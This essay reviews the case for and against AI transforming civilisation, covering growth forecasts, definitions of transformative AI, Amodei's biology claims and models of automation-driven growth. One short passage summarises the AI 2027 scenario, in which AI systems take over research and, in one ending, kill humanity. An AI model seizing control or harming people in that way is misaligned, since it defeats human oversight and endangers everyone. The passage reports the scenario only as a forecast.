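# Whether AI will transform civilisation as its supporters claim

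## What is claimed, and how large each claim is

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating, programming or proving theorems. The current argument is mostly about large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, reason and operate other software. Some of the people who build these models expect them to change civilisation at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within about a decade. Most economists who have published estimates expect a much smaller effect.

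Supporters and sceptics can both cite evidence from late 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, far too many for a person to read, but Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four machine checks on it and found no errors. Two weeks earlier, official figures had shown that American output per hour of work rose 2.1% over the year. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, against 1.5% in the previous business cycle. That is an improvement but hardly a historic break, and part of the period predates the current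 kind of AI.

Software can now solve research mathematics problems, but the national accounts barely show any effect. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises one possible reason, which is that the same models may still struggle to plan a wedding. Another is that the two sides are often making claims about different things.

### What "transformative" means

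The large claim is usually called transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Economists tend to want a number in the definition. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, uses productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average, according to the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If the average is 1.5% a year, that means 4.5% to 7.5%.

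The same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, used a different definition for a conference they convened in September 2025. They asked the speakers to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", according to *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. The phrase comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and means millions of systems that match or surpass the world's brightest minds in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. This definition specifies AI's abilities but not its effects. In one of the conference papers, the economist Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow human adoption would limit innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited. AI could therefore meet the conference's definition but fail the growth test.

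Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, offers a third version, in which AI is transformative if it changes which inputs the economy can produce more of. Before industry, land was the scarce input, and population grew to fill it. In the industrial age, factories can build more machines but not more workers, so labour is the bottleneck. Sufficiently capable AI and robots would make labour reproducible too, so the number of people would no longer limit output.

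Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers only to what a system can do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asks its panel about a demanding form, a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is therefore not a forecast about the economy. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, for example, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in capabilities is already under way but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

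### Four sizes of claim

The claims come in roughly four sizes: an effect like the internet's, like electricity's, like the Industrial Revolution's, and explosive growth, which has no precedent. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen published forecasts, and one of them, by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, gives figures for the two smaller sizes. A boost like that of the digital wave in the United States around 2000 would add about 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and one like that of electrification in 1920s Europe would add 1.3. These figures are rough (Goldman Sachs's economists credit the electric motor and the personal computer with roughly 1.5 points each), but they are good enough for sorting the claims by size.

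Several forecasts are below even the figure for the internet. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, forecasts 0.07 points a year. He assumes that 20% of American work tasks are exposed to AI and that firms can profitably automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, within ten years, saving an average of 27% in labour costs on each. The Penn Wharton Budget Model gives 0.15 points and an International Monetary Fund paper on Europe 0.2. Aghion and Bunel's own range is 0.68 to 1.3, from about the internet's figure to electricity's, and Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 is just above it. A 2023 scenario by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek reaches 2.8.

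No forecast in the collection falls between 2.8% and 18%. The 18% comes from Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in a scenario where machines take over all work within 20 years, and the highest, 30%, comes from a model by the research institute Epoch AI. The gap probably reflects method more than opinion. Most of the low forecasts add up savings on present-day tasks, while the two high ones come from models in which automation spreads until labour stops being scarce.

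The collection's column of "excess" growth mixes measures, so its figures are not directly comparable. Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital), Goldman Sachs's is for output per worker, and the two highest are whole growth rates rather than additions to an existing one. Many of the low forecasts also rely on estimates from 2023 and 2024 of what AI could do, and systems have improved a great deal since. Modellers also do not always believe their models' results. For example, Ege Erdil, lead author of the Epoch model, says he does not personally predict 30% average growth in the United States over the next ten years.

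Some forecasts from inside the industry give growth rates. Moll and Imas quote Amodei as saying that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15% a year, which is above the Industrial Revolution mark. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of 30% a year or more. Thirty percent is the usual threshold for explosive growth and well over ten times the present rate. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as 100% growth a year, though the phrase doesn't specify how long each doubling takes.

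The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel in April and May how AI will rank among technologies by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that it will rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture, and 11% with the rise of humans. In the first round of the survey, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the examples for the agriculture level were the printing press and the Industrial Revolution. The top two levels together therefore imply about a one in three chance of a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution within 14 years, which is striking, although the experts on average still considered it less likely than not.

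Growth forecasts for the next few years are much more modest. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. In every group, the median respondent expects substantial advances in AI by 2030 and yearly growth of 2.5% in gross domestic product (GDP, the market value of everything a country produces), compared with 2.0% in standard medium-run forecasts. Even the median respondent at AI companies did not expect a visible break in growth by then.

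### Thinking in levels

It is hard to judge from a yearly growth rate how much incomes will rise, so Moll and Imas advise starting with how much richer people will be in 15 years and working out the rate from that. Growth compounds, so income after *n* years at a rate *g* is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times what it was. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, since 1.047¹⁵ is about 2. A rate of 16.6% multiplies income by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30.

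The table applies the same compounding to some of the figures above, on the artificial assumption that each rate holds throughout.

| Yearly growth | Where the figure comes from | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | roughly the present rate | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 3.5% | Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points on top of 2% | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7% | Moll and Imas, doubling in 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
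| 10–15% | Amodei | 4–8 times | 17–66 times |
| 16.6% | Moll and Imas, tenfold in 15 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner; Epoch AI's model | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

In practice growth would climb gradually from 2%, so the later years would have to run even faster to reach the same level. Moll and Imas's baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is growth of 4 to 5%, which they call massive but decline to call a forecast. This is close to the lower edge of the three-to-five-times definition of transformative AI, so people who reject explosive growth may still expect growth that other economists would almost call transformative. Moll and Imas have also bet that American GDP per head will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than their argument, because a year of 12% growth would count heavily against the argument but would not lose them the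 bet.

A ten-year growth figure can combine a level effect, which makes an economy richer once before growth returns to its old rate, with a growth effect, which raises the rate itself. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's scenario has both. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work is about 60% of the economy's value, output rises once by 18%. They then add one percentage point of lasting growth because the same workers also invent things faster. With both effects, output nearly doubles in 20 years. Shenk (2026) argues in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* that past technologies, including those of the Industrial Revolution, mostly produced level effects. Korinek's account of economic eras implies that the Industrial Revolution had a growth effect, since it treats technology as stagnant before industry and as the driving force afterwards.

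### What "civilisation" adds to GDP

Civilisation includes health, science, political power, security and daily life as well as the economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' research agenda likewise treats growth as one of nine challenges. The others include decision-making power, information flows, safety risks and human well-being.

AI could have large effects on mathematics, health and security without raising GDP. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is of major importance in mathematics but adds almost nothing to output, because theorems are not sold. A cheap cure for a common disease would save lives and might well lower measured spending on health care. Moll and Imas list AI-driven cyber incidents among the things that could hold growth down, so a large effect on security would count against GDP. Agrawal and colleagues summarise a conference paper by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on how GDP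 omits free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services.

Growth without the other claimed changes is just as conceivable. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, the economy grows at 18% a year while wages fall by about 85%. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in another conference paper that AI could make central decision-making more efficient than markets, which would concentrate power however fast the economy grew. Experts expect mixed effects on daily life. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, 73% of them thought AI would make Americans better at solving problems over the next 20 years, but 68% thought it would make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships.

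Evidence about one of these is therefore not evidence about another. Weak GDP figures do not refute a claim about science, nor does success in mathematics support a claim about wages. Anyone who makes the wider claim that AI will transform health should be ready to point to death rates or years of healthy life, because a forecast is of little use if no measurement could contradict it.

### From a test score to a changed workplace

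Much of the evidence on AI comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. One that recurs in this debate comes from the research organisation METR, which estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success on software tasks. The figure describes capability, meaning what a model can do under test conditions, and covers only one kind of work.

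Turning a model into a product is a further step, which involves building software to connect it to a customer's files, setting a price and making somebody answerable for mistakes. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into regular use, with the changes in work and institutions that this requires. Shenk gives the example of medical imaging. He says that AI already reads scans more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to rely on it must deal with device regulation, malpractice liability, insurance codes and credentialing boards. Test scores do not reflect these requirements, which would remain even if the scores improved.

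Even where AI is used daily, its economic effect depends on whether it automates tasks or helps people do them. If AI helps lawyers draft contracts faster, a firm's output still depends on how many lawyers it has, but if the software handles contracts from start to finish, the firm can expand by buying computing power. Theories of explosive growth depend on full automation of this kind, because it stops the supply of labour from limiting output. Goldman Sachs's economists estimated in 2023 that AI would substitute for 7% of American jobs, complement 63% and leave 30% unaffected. They assumed that a job was likely to be replaced if AI could do at least half of its tasks and likely to benefit if the share was between 10 and 49%, though employers may not follow those thresholds.

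### Four views

The rapid-transformation view is that AI will bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution within roughly a decade. Its supporters expect AI to keep improving quickly, and many expect it to speed up AI research.

Moll and Imas hold the bounded-growth view that AI may become very capable, but work it cannot do will keep economic growth in single digits for the next ten to fifteen years. They list five assumptions that would all have to be true for growth to reach double digits.

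The slow-diffusion view is that AI will matter in the way electricity did, with effects that unfold over decades because institutions adopt it slowly. Shenk estimates that electrification took 40 years and computerisation 20, but adds that AI might speed up its own adoption by automating some of the compliance work.

Capability sceptics argue that present kinds of AI lack the reliability or understanding they would need for the large claims to be true. They point to work where success is hard to define and depends on context, such as finding the cause of a patient's cough or teaching a room of teenagers.

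## The case that transformation is near

Supporters of the rapid-transformation view disagree about dates and growth rates, but most of them rely on the same argument. It has four premises:

1. AI's capabilities will keep rising quickly.
2. They will come to cover most cognitive work, which is roughly the work that people do at a computer.
3. Once an AI system can do a job, companies can run as many copies of it as they have hardware for, so this workforce can grow as fast as factories turn out chips.
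4. AI will also do research, including research on AI, so technology will improve faster.

If all four premises hold, the supply of labour and of researchers no longer depends on the number of people. Supporters think the economy could then grow far faster than it ever has.

The first premise rests on trends. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. The length of task that models can complete has also doubled every few months (see a later section). Amodei said at Davos in January that exponential growth looks slow at first and "then it just zooms past you", according to Fortune (2026). Extrapolating these trends assumes that the money and chips for the next few doublings will be available.

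The second premise goes beyond the trends. Benchmarks contain tasks that somebody could write down and score, so rising scores are weaker evidence about work that nobody has turned into a test. O'Neill and colleagues themselves say it remains to be seen whether the trend in task length applies to real-world work. They also trace much of the disagreement about growth to this premise, because high estimates assume self-improving AGI, while low estimates assume only incremental gains.

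The third premise is partly fact, since anyone with the hardware can copy software. But the number of AI workers that a given amount of hardware could run is an estimate, and the claim that more of them would mean proportionally more output comes from growth theory. The fourth premise has some direct evidence, because AI already does part of the work in research. However, nobody has yet observed the feedback at full strength, so its eventual size is also theoretical.

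### A century of biology in a decade

The best-known account of the benefits is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks what would happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, leaving aside when that will be. Powerful AI is his other name for the "country of geniuses". Each system in it could do anything a person can do through a computer and work alone on a task for days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could direct laboratory equipment and people. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. AI has since done one of the things he gave as an example, proving unsolved theorems, but his definition includes much more.

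Amodei doesn't expect such a system to transform the world in days. He lists five things that intelligence alone cannot speed up, or can speed up only a little:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and being cleverer would not help much.
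- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however intelligent they are.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and governments slow down even technologies that work.
- **Physical laws.** A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, such as cell experiments that replace animal ones. How much AI speeds up progress therefore depends on the field, and he thinks biology is promising. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew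 about the bacterial immune system CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others. He thinks clinical trials would add only about a year per drug, because drugs that work very well need smaller trials and get faster approval. The COVID vaccines, for example, took nine months to approve. He thinks the results could include a 95% fall in cancer deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

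The argument from CRISPR is suggestive, but it relies on hindsight. It shows that biologists missed an important connection for decades, but it doesn't show that hundreds more are waiting, as Amodei guesses. His forecast for lifespan is the hardest to reconcile with his own list of limits, because a trial of a drug against ageing could take decades. He recognises this and says the most important missing piece may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, which would let researchers see results early. He also notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but this was mostly because fewer children died, and preventing those deaths takes quite different medicine from slowing ageing.

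### Forecasts for the economy

Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about invention, because an economy involves more human constraints and complexity. The highest growth rate in his essay is 20% a year for developing countries, which he calls a dream scenario. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says it would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per head is about $2,000, to China's present level in five to ten years. If the population did not grow, 20% annual growth would raise output per head to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's level would take at least the full decade.

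Amodei's statements in 2026 were also about rich countries, and some gave lower growth figures than the 10 to 15% that Moll and Imas quote. In January he told the Wall Street Journal that growth could reach 5 to 10% while unemployment rose to about 10%, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). In February, at a summit in India, he wondered whether AI could bring growth of around 10% to the developed world, and suggested 25% for India, as Business Today (2026) reported. He attached no probabilities to these figures, so they are better read as possibilities than as forecasts. He also runs a company that sells AI, and he acknowledges in his essay that such talk can sound like propaganda.

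Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, also from 2024, relies more heavily on the first and fourth premises. He adds up the growth in computing power and the improvements in algorithms, extends both trends, and finds it plausible that AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run many copies of that AI and make a decade of algorithmic progress in about a year. The growth of 30% a year or more that Moll and Imas quote from him would come in the decade ahead, as a result of what these systems could then do.

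*AI 2027* turns much the same argument into a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. In the story, AI systems at a fictional company take over the programming in early 2027, then the research, and far surpass people by around the end of that year. In one ending the AI kills humanity, and in the other a small group of people keeps control of it. The scenario is mainly about the speed of AI research and who controls the results, and less about economic growth. It also dates its events, so readers can check it against what has happened, which is rarely possible with claims this large.

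In October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spread through the economy in the coming year, according to the Financial Express. He was speaking at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. He admitted that the figure sounds far-fetched, but said it follows if the technology keeps improving.

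The figure comes from the most extreme of three scenarios that Anthropic's economists modelled. All three treat a job as a collection of tasks, some of which AI speeds up or takes over. In the modest scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did, and GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, and GDP is 8.3% higher. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself and creates almost no new knowledge work for people. GDP is 32.4% higher and growth reaches 15% a year, but total income from labour barely changes.

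According to Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?*, Anthropic says the scenarios are not forecasts and that the extreme one would probably require both self-improving AI and very rapid adoption. The model therefore assumes the disputed premises and calculates what would follow from them. Clark himself seems to doubt that adoption will be so fast. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), a month before Bangkok, he said he expected AI to become extremely capable but to "make its way into the economy more slowly". So someone can accept the first two premises and still reject the $44 trillion figure.

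### Why replacing labour could lift growth

No advanced economy has sustained annual growth anywhere near 15 or 30%, but AI might make it possible by removing labour as the bottleneck. Today a bakery that doubles its ovens without hiring more bakers will not produce twice as much bread, and each further oven adds less. If machines did all the work, the bakery could buy machines to do the bakers' jobs along with its new ovens, and doubling its capital would double its output.

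Let *K* be the economy's stock of capital, including the computers and robots that do the work, and let each unit of capital yield *a* units of output a year. Output is then *Y* = *aK*. The economy saves and invests a share *s* of its output, while a share *δ* of its capital wears out each year. Capital therefore grows by *sY* − *δK*, which equals (*sa* − *δ*)*K*. Since output is proportional to capital, it grows at the same rate:

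*g* = *sa* − *δ*

Growth equals the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus the depreciation rate. Suppose the economy saves 25% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year. If a unit of capital produces one third of a unit of output, growth is 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3%. If it produces one whole unit, growth is 0.25 × 1 − 0.05, or 20%. Reaching 30% at the same saving rate would require 1.4 units of output per unit of capital.

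The formula includes no technological progress, so growth of 20% would not require any new inventions after the machines had taken over the work. But full automation doesn't guarantee fast growth, because the machines also have to be cheap. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the American capital stock in 2019 at about $70 trillion and yearly output at about $20 trillion. That is a yield of about $0.29 a year per dollar of capital, and an automated economy with the same yield would grow by only about 2% a year.

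Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much an AI worker might cost by comparing computers with the brain. Their best guess is that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they calculate that hardware matching this would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. Their growth formula converts the cost of an AI worker into a yield on capital. The table shows this conversion for three costs, again with 25% saving and 5% depreciation.

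| Cost of one AI worker | Yearly output per unit of capital | Yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | about 33% |
| $50,000 | 0.65 | about 11% |
| $150,000 | 0.30 | about 2.5% |

The result is very sensitive to the brain's computing power, which nobody knows well. A higher estimate, 10¹⁶ operations a second, would move the economy from the first row to the last. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at 2023 prices, but they expect prices to keep halving about every two and a half years, which would make up a tenfold difference in a little over eight years. The estimate also leaves out robots. They mention a price of about $100,000 for an industrial welding robot, so physical work probably belongs further down the table.

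Depreciation also matters a great deal, because chips don't last as long as buildings. If 30% of capital wore out each year, growth in the first row would fall from about 33% to 7.5%. To get back to 30% growth, the economy would have to save 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries have done.

### Three drivers and nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu identify three drivers of explosive growth. The growing stock of AI workers is the second, and research is the first. Every factory can use a better design at the same time, while only one can use a given machine. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, its output roughly doubles, and better designs from twice as many researchers raise it further. The extra output pays for still more workers, so the growth rate keeps rising.

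Whether growth accelerates depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Let *r* be the percentage by which productivity rises in the long run when research effort rises by 1%, and let *d* measure the returns to scale on everything that investment can add, so that doubling all of it multiplies output by 2 to the power *d*. Growth accelerates if *r* + *d* is greater than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for *r* in the United States, so *d* has to exceed 0.68. At present *d* is well below 0.68 because investment cannot add people, but it might be close to 1 if investment could add labour.

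Erdil and Besiroglu find some support for the theory in history. For most of history, higher output fed a larger population, which had more ideas, and growth sped up. The acceleration stopped when families in rich countries became smaller and population growth slowed. Some economists credit institutions rather than population for long-run growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this view should lower confidence in the prediction.

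The third driver is a single large jump in output as automation spreads. Output could rise a hundredfold even if people still had to do 10% of all tasks, under assumptions that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible about how much those tasks limit output (the next section gives the formula). This would mean growth of about 30% a year if the rise took 17 years, but only 12% if it took 40. The calculation assumes unlimited machine labour on the automated tasks, but they estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. They consider this driver the weakest of the three.

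They then judge how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth, assuming that AI can widely replace human labour. They use "unlikely" for a chance of 10 to 33% and "very unlikely" for 1 to 10%.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation will hold AI back | The gains are too large, and falling costs make limits hard to enforce worldwide | Unlikely |
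| Land, energy or capital will run short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold | Unlikely |
| Automation will be slow | The last tasks to be automated free up all the others, so growth arrives late but fast | Unlikely |
| AI will not reliably do what people intend | This would have to keep a large share of tasks in human hands, perhaps a quarter | Unlikely |
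| Official statistics will miss the growth | Past errors in GDP have not been large or consistently in one direction | Unlikely |
| Research will be harder than expected | Growth in the number of AI workers might be enough by itself | Very unlikely |
| People will prefer goods and services from other people | This probably affects only 5 to 10% of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
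| Physical laws limit production | The economy is still very far from those limits | Very unlikely |

Each of the nine objections looks weak alone, but if they were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%, depending on which end of each range is right. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this estimate is too pessimistic because the objections are related. If very capable AI turns out to be good at getting around one bottleneck, it is probably good at getting around others. They conclude that explosive growth is about as likely as not, which on their scale means 33% to 66%, and they consider any estimate below 20% unreasonable.

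This verdict supports the claim that transformation is near less than it may seem to, because it applies only if AI can do most or all of the work in the economy, and it covers the whole century. Some of the replies are also about quantity, while the objection is about speed. For example, the Earth receives a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, but the power stations needed to capture more of it could still take a long time to build. The paper's best precedent for speed is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached 15% at its peak. Explosive growth would have to be twice as fast as that peak, though AI would be helping to do the building.

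### Growth before full automation

The derivation above assumes that machines do all the work, which could be a long way off even if the supporters are right. Epoch AI built a model called GATE to study the transition to full automation. In GATE, investors pay for chips and AI research, which allow AI to do more tasks. More AI workers then raise output, and part of that output goes into further investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating 50 to 70% of them.

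They had not expected such fast growth so early, and it depends on several strong assumptions:

- A task counts as automated as soon as AI is capable of doing it, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. The model has no delay for companies to adopt the technology.
- Tasks hold each other back only moderately. The setting that controls this, the substitution parameter, is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6.
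- Investors put in as much money as would be best for the economy. For 2025 this was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output.
- Robots are not modelled separately, so manual work has no extra obstacles of its own, and neither does market power hold back production.

But one omission tends to lower GATE's growth estimates. The model has no growth in total factor productivity, so it leaves out any general improvement in technology that AI research might bring.

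Potlogea and Ho do not take their model's default results literally, and they call one of them, growth of 23% in 2027, extremely unlikely. To make the model more cautious, they added three obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors fear that AI may never automate more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lose their tasks cannot move to others. With all three, the model still produced growth of 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and explosive growth at around full automation.

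The 12% figure is probably the more useful of the two, since it allows for some serious obstacles and is still several times the present rate. But it does not allow for slow adoption, the obstacle that Clark expects and many economists emphasise. A survey finding that AI can help with 30% of tasks would not meet GATE's condition of "automating 30% of tasks", because the AI has to be able to do them without a person.

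The investment figures are the clearest sign that something is missing from the model. Stargate, the OpenAI infrastructure project that Potlogea and Ho use for comparison, is a $500 billion commitment, or 2% of the optimal investment in GATE for a single year. Adding the first two obstacles lowers the optimal investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far more than anyone is spending. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, because full automation could capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that workers earn each year. They also accept that investors may know about obstacles that the model lacks, and say they cannot identify the main reason for the gap.

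## The case that growth will rise but not explode

Potlogea and Ho could not explain why investors spend so much less on AI than would be optimal in GATE. Many economists would say that investors are spending about the right amount. These economists think that AI may become extraordinarily capable, but that the tasks it cannot do will limit the value of the work it does.

In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview by Mounk, Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, says AI is probably as big a revolution as the Industrial Revolution. He expects productivity growth to speed up, but by less than many people in Silicon Valley expect. He argues that however many cancer drugs AI invents, each would still need years of clinical trials. Amodei agrees that trials would slow progress, but thinks they would add only about a year for drugs that work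 very well.

Other economists forecast much less, usually because they expect AI to affect only a small part of the economy. Acemoglu's forecast, 0.07 percentage points a year, is the best known.

### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu's method is to add up cost savings. If bookkeeping makes up 10% of a restaurant's costs and AI makes it 30% cheaper, the restaurant's total costs fall by 3%. Economists call the general version Hulten's theorem: total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the share of the economy's costs that AI affects, times the average saving on them. Acemoglu splits this into four inputs:

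TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of value added

Aghion and Bunel use the same formula with different inputs. The table gives both sets of inputs, which come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
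| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Acemoglu's inputs multiply to 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66%, and Aghion and Bunel's to 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8%. All four of Aghion and Bunel's inputs are higher, and the differences compound. Most of the gap comes from the first two inputs, the share of tasks exposed to AI and the share of those worth automating, which together determine how much work AI takes on. If Acemoglu used their figures for these two and kept his other two, his answer would rise to 4.3%.

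How good AI is at the tasks matters little here. Even if AI did all of Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks at no cost, productivity would rise by only 2.5%.

Both sets of inputs date from 2024, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has more recent ones. It estimates that AI affected about 14% of American labour tasks in mid-2026, but that people used it only one in ten times such a task came up, or for 1.4% of all labour tasks. Based on field trials and leading firms, it assumes that costs fall by roughly 26 to 36% where people use AI. The low end is about Acemoglu's figure, and the high end is a little below Aghion and Bunel's. Use is still well below Acemoglu's 4.6%, but he allowed ten years to reach that level, and use now has to grow only a little more than threefold to get there.

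The formula also leaves out gains from new products and faster research, because it counts only savings on work that people already do.

*From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026), by a writer with a research group at Oxford, gives a simpler estimate. Manufacturing and professions such as law and banking make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20%. Care, construction and hospitality would gain little. AI might even slow growth in some ways. For example, if it helps people live longer while treatments for dementia lag behind, more workers will have to go into elderly care. Still, a 20% gain spread over ten years would be 1.8% a year, which is more than Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points.

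### If half of all work became free

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. When AI makes a large share of tasks very cheap, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If *σ* is 0.5 and the price of a task falls by 10% relative to the others, firms use only about 5% more of it, so they spend less on it than before.

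Let *ωᵢ* be the share of total spending that goes on task *i*, and choose units so that every task costs 1 at the start. With a constant *σ*, the cost of producing one unit of output is

*P* = (Σ *ωᵢcᵢ*^(1−*σ*))^(1/(1−*σ*))

where *cᵢ* is the cost of task *i*. *P* starts at 1. Now let AI do a share *s* of the tasks for nothing. Since *σ* is below 1, the exponent 1 − *σ* is positive, and the terms for the free tasks drop to zero. The remaining tasks still cost 1 each and have a combined weight of 1 − *s*, so *P* falls to (1 − *s*)^(1/(1−*σ*)). The same resources can then produce 1/*P* times as much:

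output multiple = (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−*σ*))

If half of all tasks become free and *σ* is 0.5, output rises to 0.5^(−2), or four times its old level. Output doubles once because the free tasks no longer limit it, and again because the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, which then have twice as many workers. A fourfold rise is growth of 14.9% a year if it takes ten years, and 4.7% a year if it takes thirty.

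In their simplest example, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that nobody changes tasks, so output only doubles. The table gives results both with and without workers changing tasks. The growth rates assume that workers do change tasks, and are in addition to ordinary growth. Chad Jones also worked on the scenarios with Korinek.

| Tasks that become free | *σ* | Output if workers stay | Output if workers move | Yearly growth over 10 years | Yearly growth over 30 years |
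| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| Half | 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 10.4% | 3.4% |
| Half | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 39% | 11.6% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times | 58% | 16.6% |

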